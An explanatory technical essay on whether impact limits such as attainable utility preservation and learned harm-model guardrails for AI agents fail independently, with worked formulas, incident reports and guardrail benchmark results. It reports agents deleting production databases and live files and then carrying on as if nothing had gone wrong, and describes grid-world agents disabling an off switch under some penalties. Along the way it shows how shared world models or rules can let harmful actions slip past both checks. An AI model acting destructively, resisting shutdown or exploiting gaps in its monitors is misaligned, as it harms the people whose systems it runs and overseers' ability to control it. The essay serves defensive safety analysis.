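# Whether value-free impact limits and learned harm models in AI agents fail independently

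## What the two layers do and what independence would mean

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or moving money. Some proposals for preventing such a program from doing serious damage use two layers of protection. An *impact limit* is a cap or penalty on how much the agent changes its surroundings, calculated without information about what people value. A *learned harm model* is a trained model that scores an action, or its predicted result, as harmful or acceptable. An action goes ahead only if both layers allow it. The argument for using both is that a harmful action would have to get past each of them. The strength of that argument depends on how often both layers allow the same harmful actions, which can't be determined from the quality of either layer alone.

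### A server agent

A software agent might maintain the servers of a mid-sized online shop. Staff give it tasks in plain language, such as freeing disk space on the machine that handles orders, and it has administrator powers to delete files, restart programs, change permissions and install updates. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts such an agent with a chatbot, whose mistake is a wrong statement that the user can notice and discard. A mistake by the server agent changes the machine, and the agent's next steps build on that change.

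Suppose the agent frees the space by deleting old logs that the accountants need for an audit. The loss of those logs is a *side effect*, a change that an agent causes but its task did not call for. There are many real examples. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 207 incidents and exploits in which agents mishandled files. Of these, 44% involved writing, often over something valuable, 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaking secrets such as access keys. In 68% of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Even harmless instructions can cause side effects. In the experiments of *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a request to keep something up to date could lead an agent to install permanent background programs, and a request to make files accessible to a team could lead it to loosen permissions far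 too widely.

To choose a command, the agent needs a *world model*, which represents what is on the servers and predicts what the command will do. In an agent that runs on a language model, this is seldom a separate part; the trained network, the agent's notes and the output of its last few commands all contribute. A world model can be wrong about plain facts. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported a case from July 2026 in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a company's live environment for a test one and destroyed the database. Backups saved only part of the data.

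A world model can also go wrong in its *ontology*, the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world. For the server agent these are files, folders, databases, users, permissions and running programs. These errors are harder to spot than a wrong fact, because the description has no place for the thing it leaves out. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that a developer asked a coding agent to work on copies of some files and leave the originals alone. The test environment held 614 Windows "junctions", which look like folders but point to a location elsewhere on the computer. During clean-up, the agent followed them as though they were ordinary folders and deleted 48,218 live files in less than two minutes. The underlying model may have learned about junctions in general, but the world model used for the clean-up seems to have represented them only as folders.

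Such errors become more likely under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use. For example, the server agent might be trained on machines where everything in a folder named "tmp" is disposable, then deployed at a shop whose billing staff keep unsent invoices there. *The Memory Trap* (2026) deliberately created a small shift. An agent first completed a harmless scripted job, such as a file clean-up, then started a new session with a memory of that job and a different task, such as changing a payment. The right behaviour on the new task did not depend on the memory, so any harmful difference from an agent without the memory had to come from the memory itself. The experiments showed that a memory of harmless work can lead an agent to take an irreversible step without asking the user or running a check that would have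 revealed a problem.

### What each layer is for

The impact limit protects against mistakes in the goal that designers give the agent. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its goal was badly specified. The designers can correct the goal at once, but the equipment stays broken. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. The other goals can be random. In small grid worlds, five of them were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had described to it. Language-model agents have related but rougher methods, such as POLAR, a guard that *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes as blocking tool calls that are hard to reverse.

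If the server agent deletes the order database and its backups, it can no longer do many things it could have done before. An impact limit can detect that loss without encoding the fact that customers want their parcels. Turner favoured leaving values out of the limit so that it would still hold if the attempt to teach a machine values failed.

In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI alignment, thought that bad side effects in the real world were too complex to define easily, and that attainable utility preservation seemed to avoid this difficulty by trying to prevent only catastrophic ones. If so, an AI made safe only by this method could not safely pursue an ordinary goal such as inventing a better widget. People would have to reserve it for work important enough to justify risking lesser damage.

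Dai offered this as an intuition. A jammed crate is a large change in a grid world that contains little else, so the tests with crates and vases don't refute it, even though neither involves a catastrophe. On a company's network, a limit strict enough to react to one deleted log would probably stop most maintenance too. Anyone who wants useful work from the server agent will set a looser limit, which won't stop everyday harm.

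The learned harm model can catch harmful actions that the impact limit misses because they don't change the servers much, such as deleting the audit logs, looking at a colleague's payslip or sending a customer an insulting message. In ordinary use it provides most of the protection.

### Where the two remits overlap

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call safety techniques redundant when each is meant to be sufficient by itself. By that standard, the two layers are redundant for only some of the server agent's possible actions.

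| Action by the server agent | Should the impact limit stop it? | Should the harm model stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the order database and its backups | Yes | Yes |
| Open a colleague's payslip | No, the change is too small | Yes |
| Let a security certificate expire | No, inaction is the baseline | Yes, if it scores omissions |
| Move every service to a new data centre, as staff asked | No, though it may do so | No |

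If the harm model passes the payslip, the impact limit will not catch it. Such harms get through at the harm model's own error rate, however good the impact limit is. A layer that wrongly blocks the data-centre move delays the company but lets no harm through. Independence therefore matters only for actions like the one in the top row, which are both large and harmful and which both layers should stop. ITPro's *Agent 009… the nine-second warning* describes a real example, in which an agent at PocketOS, a supplier of software to car-rental firms, deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds while attempting an assigned task. The agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying.

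Pooling small and large harmful actions can hide a failure that the two layers share. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful actions, 900 small and 100 large. The impact limit passes all 900 small ones, as it should, and 10 of the large ones. The harm model passes 9 of the small ones and the same 10 large ones. Over the whole set, the impact limit passes 91% and the harm model 1.9%. If the layers failed independently, about 1.7% of the actions would pass both. The observed figure is 1.9%, so the layers look almost independent. Among the 100 large actions, which both layers are meant to stop, each layer misses 10%. Independent layers would jointly miss 1% of these, but these two jointly miss 10%, so neither layer stops any large action that the other misses.

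The first task, before any measurement, is to list the large harmful actions that both layers should stop. Safety engineers have a routine for this, the hazard and operability study, which McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) describe in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Analysts work through a system with prompt words and ask how each deviation could arise. Under "commission" (something happening that nobody intended), they might list the deletion of a live database. "Too much" could cover a clean-up that is right for one folder but runs on the whole disk, and "other than" could cover the correct command on the wrong machine. "Omission" would cover the expired certificate, but that drops off the list because Turner and colleagues' preferred baseline gives inaction a penalty of zero. The list also has to be specific to the company, because deleting a database, which is routine on a test server,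 would be ruinous on the order server.

The company will have to justify including or leaving out some entries on its list, such as leaks. Sending out an administrator password changes almost nothing on the servers, but the eventual damage may be enormous. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts leaks among the inherently irreversible effects, since nobody can make a reader forget a credential. If the company puts leaks on the list, its impact limit may miss nearly all of them. If it leaves them off, it should recognize that it is relying on the harm model alone for one of the worst things the agent can do.

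### Independence, common causes and common modes

The usual picture of layered protection comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compared each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese (*Human error*, Reason 2000). Every slice has holes that open, shut and move about, and an accident normally happens only when the holes in many slices briefly line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* gives a stronger reading of the metaphor, in which the holes open and close at random and line up by chance.

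In Reason's own account, some holes come from active failures, the slips and mistakes of people at the controls, and these are mostly short-lived. Others come from latent conditions, such as a faulty design or an unreliable alarm, which may lie dormant for years. An inventory that still lists last year's servers is a latent condition for the server agent. If both layers rely on it, they have a hole in the same place until somebody corrects the inventory. Reason adds that people can find and fix latent conditions before an accident, which is seldom possible with slips.

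The chance reading corresponds to *independence* in the sense of probability theory. Two layers fail independently when

P(both miss) = P(impact limit misses) × P(harm model misses)

where a *miss* means that a layer passes a harmful action it should have stopped, and the probabilities run over the listed actions, weighted by how often the agent would propose them. Suppose each layer misses 1 in 100. Out of a million such actions the impact limit passes 10,000. If the failures are independent, the harm model passes 100 of those, a joint rate of 1 in 10,000. If the layers always fail together it passes all 10,000, and the joint rate is 1 in 100, the same as for a single layer.

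If the layers are independent, the harm model's chance of missing an action stays at 1 in 100 even when the impact limit has missed it. If that chance rises to 1 in 10, the joint miss rate becomes 1 in 1,000, which is still better than one layer alone but ten times the 1 in 10,000 that independence would give. The joint rate can also be lower than under independence, and it falls to zero if the layers never miss the same action, so independence is a reference point and not the best possible result.

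The independence assumption matters more as layers are added. Dung and Mai consider ten techniques that each fail 1 time in 10. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, but 1 time in 10 if they are perfectly correlated. They then compared seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of the conditions under which one fails are conditions under which others fail too. None of the seven is an impact limit, so this finding does not settle whether impact limits and learned harm models fail independently.

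Engineers distinguish *common-cause failures*, in which a single cause disables several components, from *common-mode failures*, in which several components fail in the same way. Suppose two gas alarms in a boiler room share a power supply. If the supply fails and both alarms fall silent, the failure is both common-cause and common-mode. If a voltage surge leaves one alarm dead and the other ringing continuously, the failures have a common cause but different modes. If dust clogs one alarm's sensor in the same week that a builder cuts the other's cable, both alarms fail by falling silent, but for unrelated reasons.

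Definitions differ on whether common-mode failures must share a cause. Electropedia's *common mode failures* (2024), an entry in the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, allows them to have different causes, whereas Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), which takes its definition from the International Atomic Energy Agency, requires a single event or cause. The 2024 sense suits the server agent better. Under that definition, every joint miss is a common-mode failure because both layers have passed a harmful action, but it remains open how many joint misses also have a common cause. Unconnected faults will sometimes coincide, at roughly the rate given by the product of the two layers' miss rates, and misses from a shared cause add to that rate.

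In its failure records, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) counts an event as common-cause only if it has a single shared cause and a coupling mechanism, the link through which the cause reaches each component. In the boiler room, the link is the wiring. The NRC's *Item C-13* at first concerned identical components in identical conditions and later also covered the use of the same sensors for both control and protection. A server agent has the same arrangement if the two layers predict the effects of its commands with the world model it uses to plan them.

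## Working out what an impact limit depends on

An impact limit of the kind Turner and colleagues proposed compares a prediction of what happens if the agent acts with a prediction of what happens if it does nothing, rather than measuring damage directly. Whether the limit shares failures with a learned harm model therefore depends largely on where those predictions come from.

### The general form

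Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalty in a form that fits most later proposals. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(actual state; baseline state)

The task reward is the designers' score for doing the job. The *baseline* is the state the world would have been in by default. The *deviation measure* d is a number for how far apart the two states are, and β is a weight.

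The weight on the penalty lets the agent make large changes when its task requires them. An agent told to cross a room should walk round a vase, but an agent told to make an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette. But a large enough task reward outweighs any penalty, even if the designers specified that reward badly. A cap blocks every action whose deviation exceeds a threshold, whatever the reward.

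Someone still has to set the weight or the cap. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes the usual advice, which is to start with a weight so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent completes its task. This works only if there is a stable range of weights at which the agent is useful but not harmful, and if people can tell when they have left that range.

### Baselines

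The simplest baseline is the starting state, but it penalises the agent for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent penalised for departures from the starting state has a reason to take the sushi off the belt. On the online shop's servers, the same kind of agent would have a reason to stop customers placing orders.

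The *initial inaction baseline* is the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. New orders then appear on both sides of the comparison and cancel out. However, the agent keeps incurring a penalty for the results of its own task. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the intact vase counts as a deviation. The agent can collect the reward and then lower its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is called *offsetting*.

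The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Turner and colleagues introduced, compares each action with doing nothing in the agent's current state. The penalty counts each change once, so the agent gains nothing by undoing the change.

On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the server agent schedules a deletion for midnight, the files look the same a second later. By midnight the deletion is part of the baseline, because it would happen even if the agent now stopped. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which predicts several steps ahead both with and without the action, assuming the agent does nothing afterward.

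Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, described a problem with rollouts. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, on a day when the wind will knock over a vase unless somebody shuts the door. The rollout penalizes the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. The broken vase then becomes the default, so the agent doesn't reduce its penalty by closing the door. The initial baseline does give the agent a reason to close it, so Krakovna and colleagues recommended that baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, considered the problem unsolved. Designers want the agent to shut the door but not to put the rescued vase back on the belt, and neither baseline distinguishes between these actions.

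Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes and the coffee in it spills anyway, so the stepwise baseline gives the agent no penalty for spilling the coffee. A server agent halfway through moving a database may be in the same position. If stopping would corrupt the data, another command that corrupts it doesn't count as a deviation.

Some of these misses come from the limit's own design and would occur even with perfect predictions, so they are no particular reason to expect the harm model to miss the same action.

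A model has to predict the inaction state, because nobody can observe it once the agent has acted. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues took it from a perfect simulator. In 2020, the same group estimated it from the agent's experience of doing nothing. Where the agent had not yet tried doing nothing, they assumed the state would stay the same. This worked about as well as an exact baseline in their grid worlds, but the same assumption would often be wrong on a live server that changes every second.

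### Relative reachability

*Relative reachability* measures deviation by the states that the agent can no longer easily get to. It starts from the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = the highest achievable average of γ^N

N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor, usually just below 1. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has reachability 0.81, and a state the agent can't reach has reachability 0.

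An older measure considered only whether the agent could return to the baseline state. Any irreversible action earned the maximum penalty, so breaking a hundred vases cost no more than breaking one. Relative reachability instead averages over all states:

d = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(actual; s), 0)

The method calculates how much less reachable each state is from the actual state than from the baseline, ignoring any gains. Suppose a toy server has 1,000 possible states, and γ = 1, so that each state is either reachable or not. After doing nothing, the agent could reach 900 of them. If it deletes a log, it can reach 880 of those 900, for a penalty of 20/1,000 = 0.02. If it deletes the order database and its backups, it can reach only 400 of the 900, for a penalty of 500/1,000 = 0.5.

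In the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent began with every state marked as unreachable from every other and added routes as it travelled them. A state to which it had found no route had a reachability of 0 on both sides of the subtraction, so it added nothing to the penalty. The limit is therefore more permissive when the agent knows fewer routes. For example, an agent that had never restored a backup could delete one without any penalty for the states that the backup made reachable. The exact calculation is impractical beyond grid worlds because it covers every pair of states.

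### Attainable utility preservation

In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the deviation is the change in the agent's ability to pursue its other goals, known as *auxiliary goals*. For goal i, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could collect on that goal, with later rewards discounted, if it takes action a in state s. Writing ∅ for doing nothing, Turner and colleagues calculate

penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

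scale = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

AUP reward = task reward − λ × penalty / scale

The division is there because reward units are arbitrary. Without it, doubling every auxiliary reward would double the penalty. An action that leaves the agent unable to pursue any auxiliary goal has a scaled penalty of 1.

Suppose the server agent has three auxiliary goals, which reward certain arrangements of disk space, running programs and stored records. If the agent does nothing, the attainable values for these goals are 10, 8 and 6. If it runs a deletion command, they are 9, 8 and 3. The penalty is 1 + 0 + 3 = 4. Dividing it by the scale, 10 + 8 + 6 = 24, gives about 0.17, so a cap of 0.10 blocks the command.

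Now suppose the world model wrongly represents the records as duplicates of files stored elsewhere, and predicts (10, 8, 5.8). The penalty is 0.2, or about 0.008 after division, and the command passes. Only the prediction has changed between the two cases. The cap tolerates some error in the prediction. It blocks any command with a penalty above 2.4, so it would have stopped this one if the prediction had captured a little more than 60% of the real change.

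A mistake about the baseline can have the same effect. If the agent wrongly predicts that a scheduled job is about to delete those records anyway, it also predicts (9, 8, 3) for inaction. The penalty is then zero, even though the agent has correctly predicted the effects of its own command.

AUP counts gains as well as losses in what the agent can do, so that it penalizes the agent for avoiding shutdown. If people would switch the agent off when it does nothing, disabling the switch increases its ability to achieve almost any goal, and a measure that counts only losses doesn't penalize that increase. When Krakovna and colleagues tested this with the initial inaction baseline, agents using the loss-only versions of AUP and relative reachability disabled the switch, while agents using the versions that counted both gains and losses did not.

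Turner and colleagues also used an off switch to show that AUP can greatly underestimate a delayed effect without a rollout. Their single auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the switch will turn the agent off unless the agent disables it within two steps. With their discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now has a value of 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250. This is why AUP without rollouts failed their off-switch test.

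### Future tasks

The *future-tasks method* rewards the agent for leaving the world fit for whatever it might have to do next. Krakovna and colleagues represent each possible future task as a single goal state. If the agent would need N steps to reach the goal from the actual state and N′ steps from the baseline state, the value of that task is

V_i = the average of γ^max(N, N′)

The agent's extra reward is β × D × Σ F(i) V_i, where F(i) is the probability of task i, and D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

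With γ = 0.9 and a goal three steps from the baseline, the task is worth 0.73 if the agent leaves the goal three steps away and 0.35 if it lengthens the route to ten steps. Shortening the route to one step still gives 0.73, because the formula uses the longer of the agent's route and the baseline's. If the baseline offers no route, the task is worth nothing whatever the agent does, so the method gives the agent no reason to rescue the sushi. In a world without chance events, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

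The experiments compared an exact calculation of these values with a neural network's estimates, which shows directly how much performance is lost when the values are learned. The figures are average side effects per episode.

| Grid world | No extra reward | Exact values | Learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | 1 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Box that can jam in a corner | 1 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Coins behind two boxes | 2 | 0 | 0.53 |
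| Coins behind three boxes | 3 | Ran out of memory | 1.04 |

The exact version prevented every side effect wherever it could run, so the definition of impact was good enough in those worlds. The remaining side effects occurred with the approximation, which was the only feasible version in the largest world. The two versions also used different discount factors and some different training lengths, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of the approximation.

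### The learned inputs

All three methods need a description of the current state, predictions of how it will change, and values for what the agent could do afterwards, each expressed in some representation of the world. The grid-world researchers could supply most of this themselves, but a server agent would have to learn nearly all of it.

| Input | Source in the grid-world tests | Source for a server agent | An error that could hide a deletion |
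|---|---|---|---|
| Current state | Direct observation | Command output and notes, interpreted by a trained network | Taking a live machine for a test one |
| Transition predictions | A perfect simulator or recorded moves | A trained network | Predicting that a command removes a link when it removes the files behind it |
| Auxiliary values or reachability | Tables or a small network, learned by trial and error | A trained network | Treating a database as easy to rebuild |
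| State representation | The designers' grid | Features that emerged in training | Having no category for junctions |

Naiff and Goel point out that no agent has access to the true workings of the world, so it must use its own imperfect world model to estimate both the baseline and the deviation from it. If the learned harm model scores results predicted by that same world model, one false belief can affect both the impact limit and the harm model.

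The state representation causes another difficulty. In a chaotic environment, almost any action changes many small details. Lindner and colleagues explain that if the representation includes them all, nearly every action looks large. The designers can either accept an agent that does nothing or lower the limit's weight until it no longer separates serious damage from trivial change. Better prediction makes this worse, because the agent can foresee more details. A coarser representation helps, but an advanced system might replace it with its own features. Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can choose the right features without drawing on human values.

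### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley judged in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) that AUP and relative reachability needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments. The test they introduced, SafeLife, is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to their neighbours. The agent moves through the grid creating and destroying cells, and a careless move can set off a chain of changes.

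Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, scaled AUP to this game a year later. The agent's tasks concerned grey or red cells, and the researchers measured side effects by how far it disturbed green ones, which its reward ignored. Random auxiliary goals over billions of possible states would have taken far too long to learn, so they built a single goal in stages:

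1. The agent moved at random for 100,000 steps and collected images of the game.
2. An encoder, a network that compresses its input, learned to reduce each image to one number. That number became the auxiliary reward.
3. A second network trained for a million steps to estimate how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action.
4. The researchers froze the second network and used its estimates to calculate the AUP penalty while the agent learned its task for another 3.9 million steps.

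This agent had no separate simulator. The frozen network combined predicting an action's effects with estimating their value. Its input was reduced-resolution images, whereas the part of the agent that chose actions used the game's internal state. A change that disappeared when the image was shrunk could not affect the penalty.

The AUP agent caused fewer side effects on all four tasks than an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty, which was a good result for the time. Its side effects were 28% of the unpenalised agent's on the easiest building task, 39% on a building task where new cells appeared at random, 63% on a task crowded with green cells, and about 75% on a task that required removing red cells. It earned less reward than the unpenalised agent on the crowded task but matched or beat it on the others.

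A much cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from their starting state, prevented more side effects than AUP on the crowded task and the removal task, where little changed unless the agent changed it. On the task with random new cells, the penalty usually left the agent wandering without earning any reward.

The quality of the learned parts mattered. When Turner and colleagues replaced the encoder with a random compression of the image, most of the benefit disappeared on three of the four tasks. Side effects also tended to increase with the number of training levels, perhaps because one number could not describe so many levels. AUP still beat the unpenalised agent in every such comparison, including one where each episode used a new level. But all the levels came from the same generator, so the experiment did not test the frozen network under a larger distribution shift.

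*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's sum of differences from a baseline action but replaces the attainable values with arbitrary scores, which may come from smaller language models or safety critics. This removes the need to work out the best attainable reward for every auxiliary goal, one of AUP's main practical obstacles. But a safety critic has learned something about what people value, so a limit built from such critics is partly a second harm model. It is more likely to share the first harm model's mistakes than a limit built from random goals.

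### An impact limit based on beliefs

Ordinary AUP treats the current state as known. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, extended it to agents that see only part of their surroundings, as part of a design for agents that accept correction and shutdown. The new penalty is

belief penalty = (1/k) × Σ |average of u_i under b − average of u_i under b′|

where b is the agent's probability distribution over possible current states, b′ is its predicted distribution after the action, and each of the k functions u_i scores a state between 0 and 1. The current belief serves as the baseline, on the assumption that doing nothing leaves the world unchanged.

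Suppose the only function gives 1 if the shop's order history is recoverable and 0 if not. The agent is 98% confident that it is working on a test server, where a deletion would leave the order history intact. The average is 1 before the deletion and 0.98 after it, so the penalty is 0.02 and a cap of 0.10 would allow the deletion. If the agent were only 60% confident, the penalty would be 0.40 and the cap would block it. The method therefore handles doubt better than a version of AUP that plans for the single most likely state, but it gives little protection if the agent is confidently wrong about which machine is live.

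Nayebi also proved a bound on failures when the agent learns its scores imperfectly. The design combines the impact penalty with scores for deference, keeping the off switch working, truthfulness and the task itself. For a single step,

P(failure) ≤ C × (ε_control + 4 × ε_model)

The agent fails if it acts or shuts down without waiting for a person's approval, lies, or incurs an impact penalty. ε_control is how far the agent's plan falls short of the best one, ε_model is the error in the learned combined score, and C depends on the margins between the weights.

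The abstract describes the scores as learned to a given mean-squared error, which is an average, but the proof requires the error to stay below ε_model on every possible history. Suppose C is 10 and planning is perfect. If the error never exceeds 0.001, the probability of failure is at most 0.04. But if a learned score is exactly right on 999,999 of a million equally likely histories and wrong by 1 on the last, its mean-squared error is only one in a million, while its largest error is 1. The bound then becomes 40, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. An ordinary test set can show that the average error is low, but it can't rule out a large error in an unfamiliar situation.

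The bound for many steps is looser still. It includes a factor of 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term per step. The designers can satisfy the proof's conditions by choosing the weights alone only if γ is below one third. Otherwise, they must also clip the rewards. With γ = 0.3, this factor is about 73,000 for a ten-step task.

Even a perfectly learned score can miss actual damage, because the "true" penalty in the theorem also depends on beliefs. In the test-server example, the true belief penalty is 0.02, so a network that returns 0.02 has made no error, even if the machine is live and the order history is gone. If the true penalty were defined by an ideal reasoner's beliefs, a poor world model would count towards ε_model. But misleading observations, such as a test label on a live server, could still give the ideal reasoner false beliefs.

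### Limits enforced outside the agent

A company can also limit the server agent without predicting anything. The operating system can block its account from deleting certain files, a payment system can reject spending above a fixed amount, and a storage system can stop accepting deletions after the first 1,000 in an hour. These controls work the same way whatever the agent's world model contains. In the Windows junction incident, the deletion limit would have saved more than 47,000 of the 48,218 files.

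The drawback is that a quota measures impact crudely. It counts operations, so it may count removing an entire database as one deletion but stop an agent from clearing 50,000 worthless temporary files. A deletion quota also doesn't count overwriting, which can destroy a file just as thoroughly. Krakovna and colleagues accepted that fixed constraints work well when designers know exactly what the agent must avoid, but thought them too inflexible as a general protection against side effects. In 2020 they added that hand-written specifications are usually incomplete and that more capable systems will be better at finding the gaps.

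External limits also differ in how far they are value-free. A flat quota uses no information about what matters to the company, while a rule that protects the order database by name depends on somebody's decision that the database was worth protecting. Such a rule can be much more precise than a quota, but it protects only what it names, and if the names come from last year's inventory, it may protect the wrong machine.

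## Working out what a learned harm model depends on

An impact limit needs a prediction of what an action will change, but a learned harm model may not. Some harm models judge a command from its text alone, much as an administrator may stop at a recursive delete before checking what the folder contains. Others predict the command's result and then score that prediction. This gives them more information, but their scores can be wrong if the world model behind the prediction is wrong, and the impact limit may use the same world model.

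### Classifying the proposed action

The simplest harm model is a classifier, which developers often call a *guard model*. It reads the agent's task and the record of its actions, and returns a verdict. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) notes that existing guard models mainly look for forbidden actions. A guard that looks only for those has nothing to flag when the server agent lets a security certificate expire.

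Records of agents doing real damage are rare, so Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, generated their training data:

1. A planner writes a task in which one particular action is the first unsafe one.
2. A simulator plays the task out.
3. The generator goes back to the moment before the unsafe action and produces two safe continuations. In one the agent refuses, and in the other it finishes the task another way.
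4. The generator adds a harmless task with the same tools, so that the guard can't treat a tool as a warning sign in itself.

The guard is a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, fine-tuned on 3,000 examples with target answers written by GPT-5.4. Before each tool call, it reads the user's request, the tool descriptions, the history of actions and outputs, and the proposed call. It returns "safe" or "unsafe" with a risk category.

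StepGuard has no numerical threshold, so a company that installs it gets the balance between missed harms and needless blocks that Zheng and colleagues set during training. After the first stage of training, the guard judged 91.1% of unsafe actions correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The researchers then gave extra weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the guard was judging less accurately. Accuracy rose to 78.4% on safe actions and fell to 86.4% on unsafe ones.

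On two benchmarks that use hostile text to try to hijack the agent, StepGuard cut the average rate of successful attacks by 77%, while the completion rate for harmless tasks fell by only 2.8 percentage points. On a third, which includes harmful requests from users, it also cut harmful behaviour sharply, but completion of harmless tasks fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. All three benchmarks test how the agent handles malicious input, whereas most of the large harmful actions on the online shop's list would be accidents.

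Guards and agents often have a lot in common. In the StepGuard tests both were Qwen models, as were the guard and one of the agents in *ToolSafe* (2026). Both guards also read the agent's history. This is useful because whether an action is safe may depend on which files the agent opened earlier or what a tool returned, which is the reason *BraveGuard* (2026) gives for training guards on whole executions. But if the server agent mistakenly wrote "this is the test machine" twenty steps ago, the guard also reads that and may make the same mistake.

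Anthropic offers a classifier of this kind in Claude Code, its programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the classifier checks each tool call before it runs for actions such as mass deletion and leaks of sensitive data. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, quoted documentation that describes the classifier as reading the conversation and judging whether the action matches the user's request. The classifier appeared to run on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is from the same family as the agent's model.

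Most actions never reach this classifier. Anthropic uses a fixed list to let through tools that can't modify anything, such as file searches, and users can add their own rules. Auto mode drops some very broad rules, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that the other permission rules still run first. The harm layer can therefore miss an action because of a rule, not the model. If the company lets the same rule exempt a clean-up script from the impact limit, one line in a settings file can make both layers miss the same action.

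### Judging only the current screen

*OSGUARD* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests guardrails that receive much less information. Each gets the user's instruction, the current screen as an image and as structured text, and the proposed action. It doesn't get any history, forecast or statement of what the agent intends. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe, and blocks it in the last two cases. Most of the guardrails are general-purpose models with a suitable prompt, so the boundary between the labels depends on the prompt's wording.

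Human annotators labelled 324 actions from the same information. This makes the comparison fair, but a harmful action could be marked safe in the answer key if the reason it is harmful was not visible on the screen.

Gemini 3 Pro Preview agreed with the annotators on 79.9% of actions, GPT 5.1 on 63.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 60.2%. Gemini had an advantage because it had written the proposed actions in 217 of the cases. On the 58 actions from tasks with a hidden hazard, Gemini agreed with the annotators 50% of the time. The annotators had marked 31 of those actions as allowed, so a guardrail that allowed everything would have agreed with them 53% of the time.

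The hazard tasks keep an ordinary instruction and change the surroundings. For example, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube history from a browser that also holds other history, and the quickest method deletes the entire browser history. A Claude agent without a guardrail completed 28 of the 45 tasks safely and the other 17 with damage. With the Gemini guardrail, it completed 28 safely and 15 with damage, and the guardrail halted the other two. The unguarded agent did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something valuable.

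Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan concluded that the hazards that mislead agents are also hard for guardrails to recognise. The agent and the guardrail came from different companies, and the guardrail did not read the agent's history. These two separations were not enough to make them fail independently, and both still worked from the same screen.

The study also shows that a guardrail's accuracy can fall sharply under distribution shift. DeAction, an earlier guardrail, reached 84% accuracy on the benchmark its developers introduced with it. With the same underlying model, it reached 58% on OSGuard and labelled only 21% of the unsafe actions as unsafe, though it may have blocked some of the others as unrelated.

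### Scoring with a cost model

A *cost model* returns a number for how bad an action or outcome is. Its training data often consist of comparisons, because people and language models can say which of two harms is worse more easily than they can put a figure on either. The usual formula for turning comparisons into costs is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A judged worse than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(cost of A − cost of B))

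Training adjusts the harm scores until the formula fits the judgements. If deleting the order database has a harm score of 4 and deleting the audit logs a score of 1, the formula predicts that the database deletion will be judged worse 95% of the time.

*Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) applied this formula to the choices of a single language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to explain its behaviour, and obtained a severity number for each of a set of harms. A guardrail could use numbers obtained this way as penalties, but they would reflect how that model weights harms. If the agent ran on the same model, the guardrail would probably assign low penalties to the same harms that the agent gave little weight.

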